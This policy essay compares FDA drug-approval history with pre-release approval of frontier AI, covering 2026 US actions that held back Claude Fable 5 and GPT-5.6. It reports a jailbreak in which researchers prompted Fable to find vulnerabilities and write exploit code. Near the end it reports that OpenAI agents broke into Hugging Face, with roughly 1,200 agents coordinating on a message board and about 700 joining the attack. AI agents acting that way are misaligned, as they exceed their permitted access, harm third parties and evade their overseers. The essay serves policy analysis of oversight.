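The fall in new drugs would be good news if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money before 1962. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled them, they would buy a new drug eagerly and then lose interest as they learned more about it. He used prices and market shares to estimate demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. In Seidman's summary of the results,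 the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300-400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250-350 million a year.

Peltzman's weakest assumption is that doctors would learn from experience which drugs work. Patients often recover by themselves, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for decades and think it works. If doctors learn little, demand will hold steady for good and bad drugs alike, and Peltzman's method can't distinguish them. Senator Gaylord Nelson raised a similar objection at hearings in 1973, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should rarely use it.

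The FDA also said that the decline had started before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline, and he replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. An official also objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. That objection is understandable, but a regulator that refuses to make the calculation still has to decide how much delay to accept.

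Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had a better answer than Peltzman. He compared the drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their stricter system. For example, British doctors could prescribe practolol and oxprenolol to some heart patients with asthma who couldn't take the similar drug sold in America. The FDA had told Nelson's subcommittee that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. In 1974 Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, retracted that statement.

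Wardell's argument is more persuasive than Peltzman's because other experts can check it drug by drug. But Seidman notes that further side effects of these two drugs emerged after they went on sale in Britain, so part of the benefit of waiting was that these effects appeared in British patients first.

An economist working for a federal review panel concluded that the evidence was too weak for a firm judgement on the 1962 law's overall effect on consumers. That seems right. The evidence for speeding up particular decisions is better. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that lower barriers to generic drugs after 2017 benefited consumers more than they discouraged innovation, and that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But the vaccine makers still ran large randomised trials, so the vaccine evidence supports quicker testing and review, not skipping the tests.

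Peltzman thought Congress should repeal the 1962 law. Wardell preferred to release drugs earlier, but at first only to doctors or institutions equipped to monitor patients. His plan resembles the staged release that people now propose for AI. It reduces the harm from delay because some patients get the drug while investigators are still studying it.

### How strict the threshold should be

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) replaces the usual 2.5 per cent limit on the risk of a false approval with a threshold chosen to minimise the expected harm to patients.

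They measured harm on a scale from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. Wrongly approving a drug exposes each patient to side effects, which they put at 0.07. Wrongly rejecting one leaves each patient with the disease, which they put at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for diabetes. They also counted the harm from a longer trial, since every extra participant delays a good drug for everyone.

In the final version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The 2015 version gives 1.3 per cent for diabetes. By these figures, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for some deadly diseases and slightly too lenient about drugs for diabetes.

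The pancreatic cancer result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs in such trials work. If only one in ten worked, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula would give a threshold of about 4 per cent instead of 28. Even odds may be fair for a drug that has done well in phase 2. Nobody has a comparable success rate for frontier models, and a bad model could harm people who never used it, so these percentages would mean little for AI. But a regulator should still accept more risk when people lose a lot by waiting, and less when they already have a decent alternative.

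### Growth hormone

The existing alternative to a new drug can itself be dangerous, as growth hormone taken from corpses was. Children who lack the hormone stay very short, and some infants develop low blood sugar. Animal growth hormone doesn't work in people, so from 1963 an American government programme supplied the human version to nearly 7,700 children. *Human Growth and Growth Hormone* (Graber, Reiter and Rogol, 2021) reports that shortages often interrupted their treatment.

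By 1979 two groups had made human growth hormone in bacteria. The FDA approved a recombinant version on 18 October 1985. According to its maker, Genentech, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease had forced the old hormone off the market six months earlier.

By March 2026, 36 Americans and 217 people elsewhere had developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease after treatment with pituitary growth hormone, according to *Interagency Coordinating Committee on Human Growth Hormone and Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2026), published by NIDDK, the American government institute that monitors the patients. The FDA approved recombinant growth hormone six years after bacteria first produced it, but even a product in 1980 would probably have come too late for the American patients. NIDDK's *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)* reports that none of the 36 began treatment after 1977, when the programme introduced a purification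 step that greatly reduced the risk and may have eliminated it.

France is a much stronger example of the harm caused by delay. *Prion strains associated with iatrogenic CJD* reports 122 cases among 1,443 French recipients of growth hormone, or about one in 12, and all 122 received it between December 1983 and July 1985. If France had switched to a recombinant version by the end of 1983, most of them might have avoided the disease. *Iatrogenic Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease from Commercial Cadaveric Human Growth Hormone* (Appleby, Lu and colleagues, 2013) mentions an Austrian man who took a commercial product in 1984 and 1985 and became ill about 22 years later. Review was only one cause of the delay, since the FDA didn't decide what French or Austrian doctors could use, and companies needed part of those six years to increase production and run trials.

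Nobody in 1983 knew that growth hormone from cadavers was infecting people. *Cadaveric Human Growth Hormone–Associated Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease with Long Latency Period, United States* (Ribeiro, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes the 36th American patient, who started treatment in 1971 at age seven and fell ill at 58. About one in 71 Americans who started treatment before 1977 developed the disease, so a trial of 300 such children would almost certainly have included a future victim. But the shortest estimated latency in any American case was 10 years, so an ordinary trial would have ended without finding a case.

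Even after the old growth hormone had killed people, some families were warier of the new one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Families Grapple With Hormone Use*, a mother called the recombinant version "too unproven" for her 14-year-old son. That was a reasonable decision for her family, since short stature isn't fatal and he could stop treatment. A regulator deciding for everyone has to compare the new product with whatever people will use in the meantime. For a driverless car, that means human drivers rather than a car that never crashes.

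### A decision with numbers

Suppose a new product has a 0.8 chance of being safe. Releasing it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 9 if it isn't, and keeping it off the market is worth 0. The value of releasing it untested is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0

The product is probably safe, but people are better off without it. Now suppose a test catches 90 per cent of unsafe products and wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones. The chance that the product is safe and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance that it is unsafe and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Before any cost of delay, a policy of releasing it only after a pass is worth

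0.76 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.58

If the test catches only half of unsafe products, the same policy is worth

0.76 × 1 − 0.10 × 9 = −0.14

With these gains and losses, release is worthwhile only if the product is at least 90 per cent likely to be safe. Passing the good test raises that probability from 80 to about 97 per cent, but passing the poor one raises it to only 88. The regulator should therefore refuse a product that has passed only the poor test, or ask for a better test.

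Delay reduces the gain from a safe product. Suppose that gain arrives evenly over the product's life, while an unsafe product causes a single disaster as large as the full gain, whenever it is released. If a drug will sell for ten years, three months of good testing remove 2.5 per cent of the gain, and the policy is still worth 0.56. If an AI model will be obsolete in four months, the same testing removes three-quarters of the gain, and the policy is worth 0.01.

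A short release cycle can therefore make testing almost pointless, but releasing without testing is still worth −1.0. The developer would need faster tests, or tests whose results apply to several versions.

If the product is instead 95 per cent likely to be safe, releasing it untested is the better choice. Doing so is worth 0.50, while spending three of its four months on the good test reduces the value to 0.18. The dispute over AI approval is largely about which of these examples is closer to the truth. Nobody knows how likely frontier models are to be safe, or what share of unsafe models the tests catch.

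### Benefits forgone, rivals abroad and permanent losses

The gain in this example should be the improvement over what people already have. While a regulator reviewed a new chatbot, people could keep using the old one, just as diabetics could keep using pork insulin. Delay would do more harm if the new version fixed a dangerous fault or did something valuable that no earlier system could. Peltzman was also right to count products that companies never develop because approval costs too much. A small company might abandon a useful AI medical assistant before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

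Foreign competition could make a refusal less useful. If a company abroad will release a similar system anyway, refusing the domestic one might prevent only half of the possible loss. Untested release is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.5, or −0.1, which is still worse than nothing. But people who can use the foreign system also lose less of the benefit when the regulator refuses the domestic one. If they can get half of the benefit elsewhere, domestic release is worth 0.4 − 0.9, or −0.5. If the harm will happen anyway, much of the benefit usually will too, except when the benefit depends on being first, as a military advantage might.

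Losses also matter more when nobody can undo them. If a regulator could withdraw a bad product in time to cut the loss from 9 to 3, releasing it untested would be worth 0.2, and a monitored release might be sensible. If the loss were 9,000 instead, the test would have to catch about 99.96 per cent of unsafe products before a pass justified release. No test of a frontier model comes close to demonstrating that detection rate. The regulator would have to refuse the product or find evidence that the disaster was much less likely than one in five. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a patient with pancreatic cancer may die before a good drug arrives.

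### Updates, expertise and subjective audits

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson give the main libertarian objections in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They write that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before they were finished. They also argue that formal approval would give opponents of AI several chances to block it and might lead developers to move to other countries.

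The objection about updates is a good argument against reviewing every version, but a regulator could approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Moving abroad would help a developer less than Thierer and Chilson suggest, because a foreign company would need the same approval to sell in the United States. Lilly gave its first injections in London but still had to satisfy the FDA before selling Humulin at home. This argument about sales doesn't work for models that anyone can download.

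Thierer and Chilson also argue that a single AI agency would need to understand every industry that uses AI. They would rather identify gaps in the rules for particular uses and strengthen the agencies that already oversee them. Their argument is persuasive for medical software and hiring tools, but less so for a general-purpose model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, because no single industry's regulator covers all of those risks. Thierer and Chilson accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, and testing a model for these dangerous abilities requires that knowledge.

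Audits are subjective, since no scientific fact settles how to weigh privacy against accuracy. Drug regulators also have to weigh benefits against harms, and Isakov and colleagues see their method as a way to include everyone's views openly and consistently. An AI regulator could likewise publish how much weight it gave each consideration, so that people could argue about it.

### Biotechnology after Humulin

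Henry Miller regards Humulin's five-month review as a success but complains in his Cato Institute article that it proved to be an anomaly. He writes that a new drug now takes 10 to 12 years and more than $2.5 billion to reach the market, and that review times have barely improved. The FDA spent over 20 years reviewing a salmon genetically engineered to grow faster, and more than five years deciding that the Environmental Protection Agency should regulate mosquitoes engineered to control disease-carrying ones.

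Miller's figures for drugs are weak evidence against the FDA's reviewers, because estimates like these usually include laboratory research, years of trials and the cost of drugs that fail. The FDA now aims to decide on most new molecules within about a year of receiving the application, well below the 30.5-month average that Miller gives for 1982.

The genetically engineered salmon and mosquitoes are much better evidence. The FDA reviewed the salmon under a law written for animal drugs, and the mosquitoes waited while officials decided which agency should review them. AI could easily face the same problems, because one model can give medical advice, write code and tutor students. The best response is for Congress to decide in advance which agency reviews what, and to set deadlines. A missed deadline shouldn't mean automatic approval, at least for systems that could do severe and lasting harm,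 but the agency should have to explain the delay publicly.

### Large firms and the regulator

An agency can come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Thierer and Chilson think the danger is greatest when an agency regulates a single industry, because established companies can help write rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licensing in 2023, which makes this concern somewhat more plausible.

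Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that large companies would find it easier to comply. Their analysis also contains an awkward trade-off. Approval is easier to enforce when an industry has only a few companies, but that concentration could also make AI developers harder to resist.

The FDA's history shows how hard regulatory capture is to diagnose. In 1974, 11 of its scientists complained that their superiors supported them when they recommended approving drugs but harassed them when they raised doubts. A 700-page government report published in 1977, which Seidman describes, found that senior officials had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers hostile to the industry. But it also found that the industry did not dominate the agency. The officials had decided for themselves that the FDA should approve drugs more readily. A decision that pleases companies is therefore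 not proof of capture, though dissenting reviewers needed more protection than they had.

As safeguards, the regulator could publish its reasons and most of the test results, let outside scientists challenge them, and exempt systems that lack dangerous abilities. It could also run public testing laboratories so that small companies didn't have to build their own. Supporters of approval can add that without a regulator the largest developers already set their own standards. But an agency captured by the leading companies could be worse than none, because it would approve their models too easily while keeping out their competitors. A government might also use the power of review against companies it disliked.

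### When to go faster

Montazerhodjat and Lo list four programmes the FDA already uses to speed up decisions on drugs for serious conditions: fast track, breakthrough therapy, accelerated approval and priority review. Some give a quicker review, and others let the FDA rely on surrogate endpoints. An AI regulator should be more willing to copy the quicker review than the surrogate endpoints, because a quicker review reduces delay without weakening the evidence.

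Reviewers can also move faster when they already understand the product, which helped Humulin. In the numerical example, the case for a long test weakened once the product was 95 per cent likely to be safe. A cheaper version of an approved hospital assistant, with the same tools and the same use, might need only a few days of testing against the original. A new frontier model with unfamiliar abilities should take longer. The regulator would have to base this judgement on what investigators had measured, not just on how long people had used something similar. Doctors had given children growth hormone from corpses for about 20 years before anyone recognised the danger.

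## Who can hold back an AI model in the United States

The sixth premise of the argument for approving AI like drugs is that a regulator can examine a model before release and keep it off the market. A regulator that can't do both can't choose how fast to move. In June 2026 the US government tested much of this premise by holding back leading models from two companies, less than a month after the president had signed an order that created no power to do so.

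### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities to decide which models count.

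The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than that. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

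The order is less clear about who does the testing. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting up the process and consult White House offices and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order doesn't assign the testing of any particular model to one of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, has done at least some of the testing.

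The order gives nobody a veto over new models. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days after the order.

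The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might opt out, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for the work.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

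Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 on Friday afternoon to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

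Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

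The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

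Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. It said the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic added that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

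Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later tests of the Amazon technique. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, switching Fable off did very little to limit attackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in restoring Fable, but the government could have checked the results by running the same prompts on the other models.

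A stronger argument for the government's caution is that Fable shares an underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Even a bypass that unlocks something harmless shows a gap in the safeguards, and officials could reasonably worry about what the next gap would unlock. This would justify an urgent investigation, but whether it justified cutting off every user depends on evidence that the government has not published.

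On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

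Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not name a test that the model had failed in June and passed two weeks later. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones were unacceptable.

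### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. Quartz (2026) reported 20 partners and quoted a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's executives could not explain how the approvals worked; they sent officials a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

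The government was again worried about hacking. DW reports that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI did not publicly dispute this concern, but it objected to the remedy. In a blog post that Cybersecurity Dive quotes, it said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from everyone, including the people defending computers.

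Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had called Altman and warned him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. Even without that call, OpenAI would have found it difficult to refuse a request from the government, which had shut down a rival's best product two weeks earlier.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the restrictions were over. A White House official objected to the suggestion that the government had approved the release. Citing the June order, the official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This describes the order fairly, but it is unconvincing as a description of the previous two weeks, when officials had been vetting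 OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn fits the official's description much better.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Protect Democracy cites another report in which an official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

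Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

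Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the benchmarks. The FDA publishes the equivalent rules for drugs without revealing any company's secrets. There is a case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because publishing them could help a developer train its model to do well on those particular tests and could show foreign governments what American officials can detect.

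Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. According to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026), one news article reported that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the government would review models that a company can switch off after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

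In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes. It objected that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Under the first change, the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Under the second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

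Both proposals are sensible, and the second would cost very little. The research centres would be independent of the developers, but they depend on the Defense Department. In February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An assessor paid by the department might struggle to persuade Anthropic that its findings were neutral.

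In late September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, another voluntary measure added by the administration. They made promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so a company that broke one would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

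### Comparison with an FDA decision

Approval regulation requires the power to veto a product based on its test results. In June the government used something very like a veto, but it is hard to tell what part test results played in its decision.

| | FDA decision on a new drug | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | A statute that bans sale without approval | Export-control law, probably a 2018 act | None cited; officially a request |
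| **Published standard** | Safety, and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | None | None |
| **Evidence file** | The sponsor's full application | A third party's report; the company received only verbal evidence at first | A preview of the models and launch plans |
| **Stated reasons** | Grounds listed in the statute, given to the sponsor in writing | National security, without specifics | Security concerns, without a published explanation |
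| **Appeal** | A hearing, then a federal court | Private negotiation | Private negotiation |

The government has not published the Fable order or its legal basis, so the authority behind it is partly a guess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China. The Fable order covered every foreign national in the world, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of its kind. It is also unclear how a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction applies to a tool for finding software bugs.

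The right of appeal is also uncertain. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. Anthropic might still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the act, but a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 19 days it spent negotiating. A drug company whose application the FDA refuses can demand a hearing and then go to court, as Edison Pharmaceutical did.

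The comparison is slightly unfair to the government because Fable was already on sale, so the order resembled a recall more than a refusal to approve. Drug law also lets the government suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard to public health. It did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. But the government must promptly notify the company and offer it a quick hearing. An AI law could allow equally fast action and still require officials to defend their decision within a week or two.

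The libertarian Cato Institute calls the American arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks this informal system is in some ways worse than a formal licence. Cato dislikes the FDA's way of approving products, but argues that the agency must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits Congress has set. In the AI cases, Cato says, outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

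That criticism is largely right about GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission that the government said it did not require. Cato also claims that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. This claim has less support, because Anthropic let the government test Fable before the launch and still lost its product. But Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so the order may have been a response to that refusal. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later make that less likely, though they don't rule it out.

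A published standard would have helped everyone judge these suspicions, because an argument about a score would have been much easier to follow than one about "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a standard for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure because older models could do the same things. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator should set the scores that trigger action.

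### What legislation would add

In its June statement, Anthropic supported in principle a government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Only Congress can create such a process for the whole country.

In July the Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), a bill before Congress, would require developers to evaluate certain AI systems before deployment. As its title suggests, the bill is mainly about discrimination, so it would be poorly suited to catching a model that helps hackers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, is closer to the subject of the June cases and would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Congressional Research Service does not describe either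 proposal as requiring a regulator's permission before release.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

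Anthropic's draft would supply the legal authority, reasons and independent judge that were missing in June. Under it, the government would probably have lost the Fable case if the company's account of the evidence is right. But the draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug law requires a sponsor to show that its product is safe and effective. When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. A court would rarely find an unfamiliar risk "imminent", so most models whose safety is in doubt would reach the market.

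Three states have already passed laws on frontier developers:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
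- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

Of the three, only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. None makes a developer pass a specific test or get permission before releasing a model. They are mostly disclosure laws, and they let companies decide what their own frameworks should require. The penalties are also modest. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the largest.

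The state laws could still help a future regulator set up an approval process. If a company has published the tests it plans to run and an auditor has checked whether it ran them, the regulator can compare that company's practice with others'. The Illinois audits would be the most useful for this, but the first ones are more than a year away.

### Staff, access and unreleased models

If Congress did create a veto, the regulator would need staff who could use it well. The number needed for the tests themselves is probably manageable. If six developers each released a covered model every two months, there would be 36 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, about three would be under way at any time. With 20 specialists on each, the regulator would need about 60 people, plus others to write standards, inspect companies and investigate incidents.

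Finding the right 60 people would be harder. They would need to understand frontier models as well as the developers do, and many would need security clearances. Companies competing for the same people can pay much more than the government. The regulator would also need a lot of computing power. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators a "significant compute allocation" and to have some of its technical staff work alongside them. This is generous, but a regulator shouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company it may have to refuse. Drug companies also help pay for the FDA's reviews, but through fees set under federal law, which a company can't withdraw when it dislikes a decision.

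Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI, has argued that the government should publish standard testing tools, according to Protect Democracy. Publishing them would reduce dependence on developers and let outsiders repeat the government's tests, though the most sensitive ones would probably have to stay secret.

Access to a company's internal records is a bigger problem than staff, because the most worrying events may happen before the company submits anything. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy, they worked out from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Testing the finished model could not have revealed this. The investigators needed OpenAI's internal records,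 which they got only because OpenAI agreed to share them after the attack.

Two developers have since given outside evaluators earlier access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

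These arrangements are good evidence that close outside scrutiny is practical. Developers have often had reasons to keep outsiders away from unreleased models, such as the risk of exposing trade secrets or having the model stolen, but two of the leading companies now evidently think they can manage those risks. A regulator could cite this precedent when asking for similar access.

But this arrangement is weaker than bank examination. A bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may look at, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts. Six people also can't watch everything in a company whose agents may produce millions of transcripts. They will see the most if employees tell them where to look, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters as much as their presence on site.

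To do the same job with legal force, a regulator would need to know about a powerful model before its developer asked to release it. Executive Order 14409 lets developers consult the government about models "under development", but they can legally say nothing. A statute could require notice before a very large training run and again before the company uses the model widely in its own work. The IND gives the FDA similar notice before an American drug trial. The statute could also give inspectors a right to see test results, incident reports and the logs of internal agents.

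The events of June suggest that withholding release is the easier half of the sixth premise, at least for models that American companies run on their own computers. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours. The government could not have forced a similar shutdown of a model whose weights were already public, or of Kimi K2.7 on servers in China. It was much less able to observe development. Although it helped to test Fable before launch, the evidence behind the order came from another company's researchers.

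The regulator's independence would matter as much as its access. On 8 November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff of the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. White House officials may have wanted expert advice quickly, but the White House also negotiates with AI companies over military contracts, export controls and voluntary commitments. If its staff also see the test results first, a company will struggle to tell whether its model was refused because of the model itself or for some other reason.
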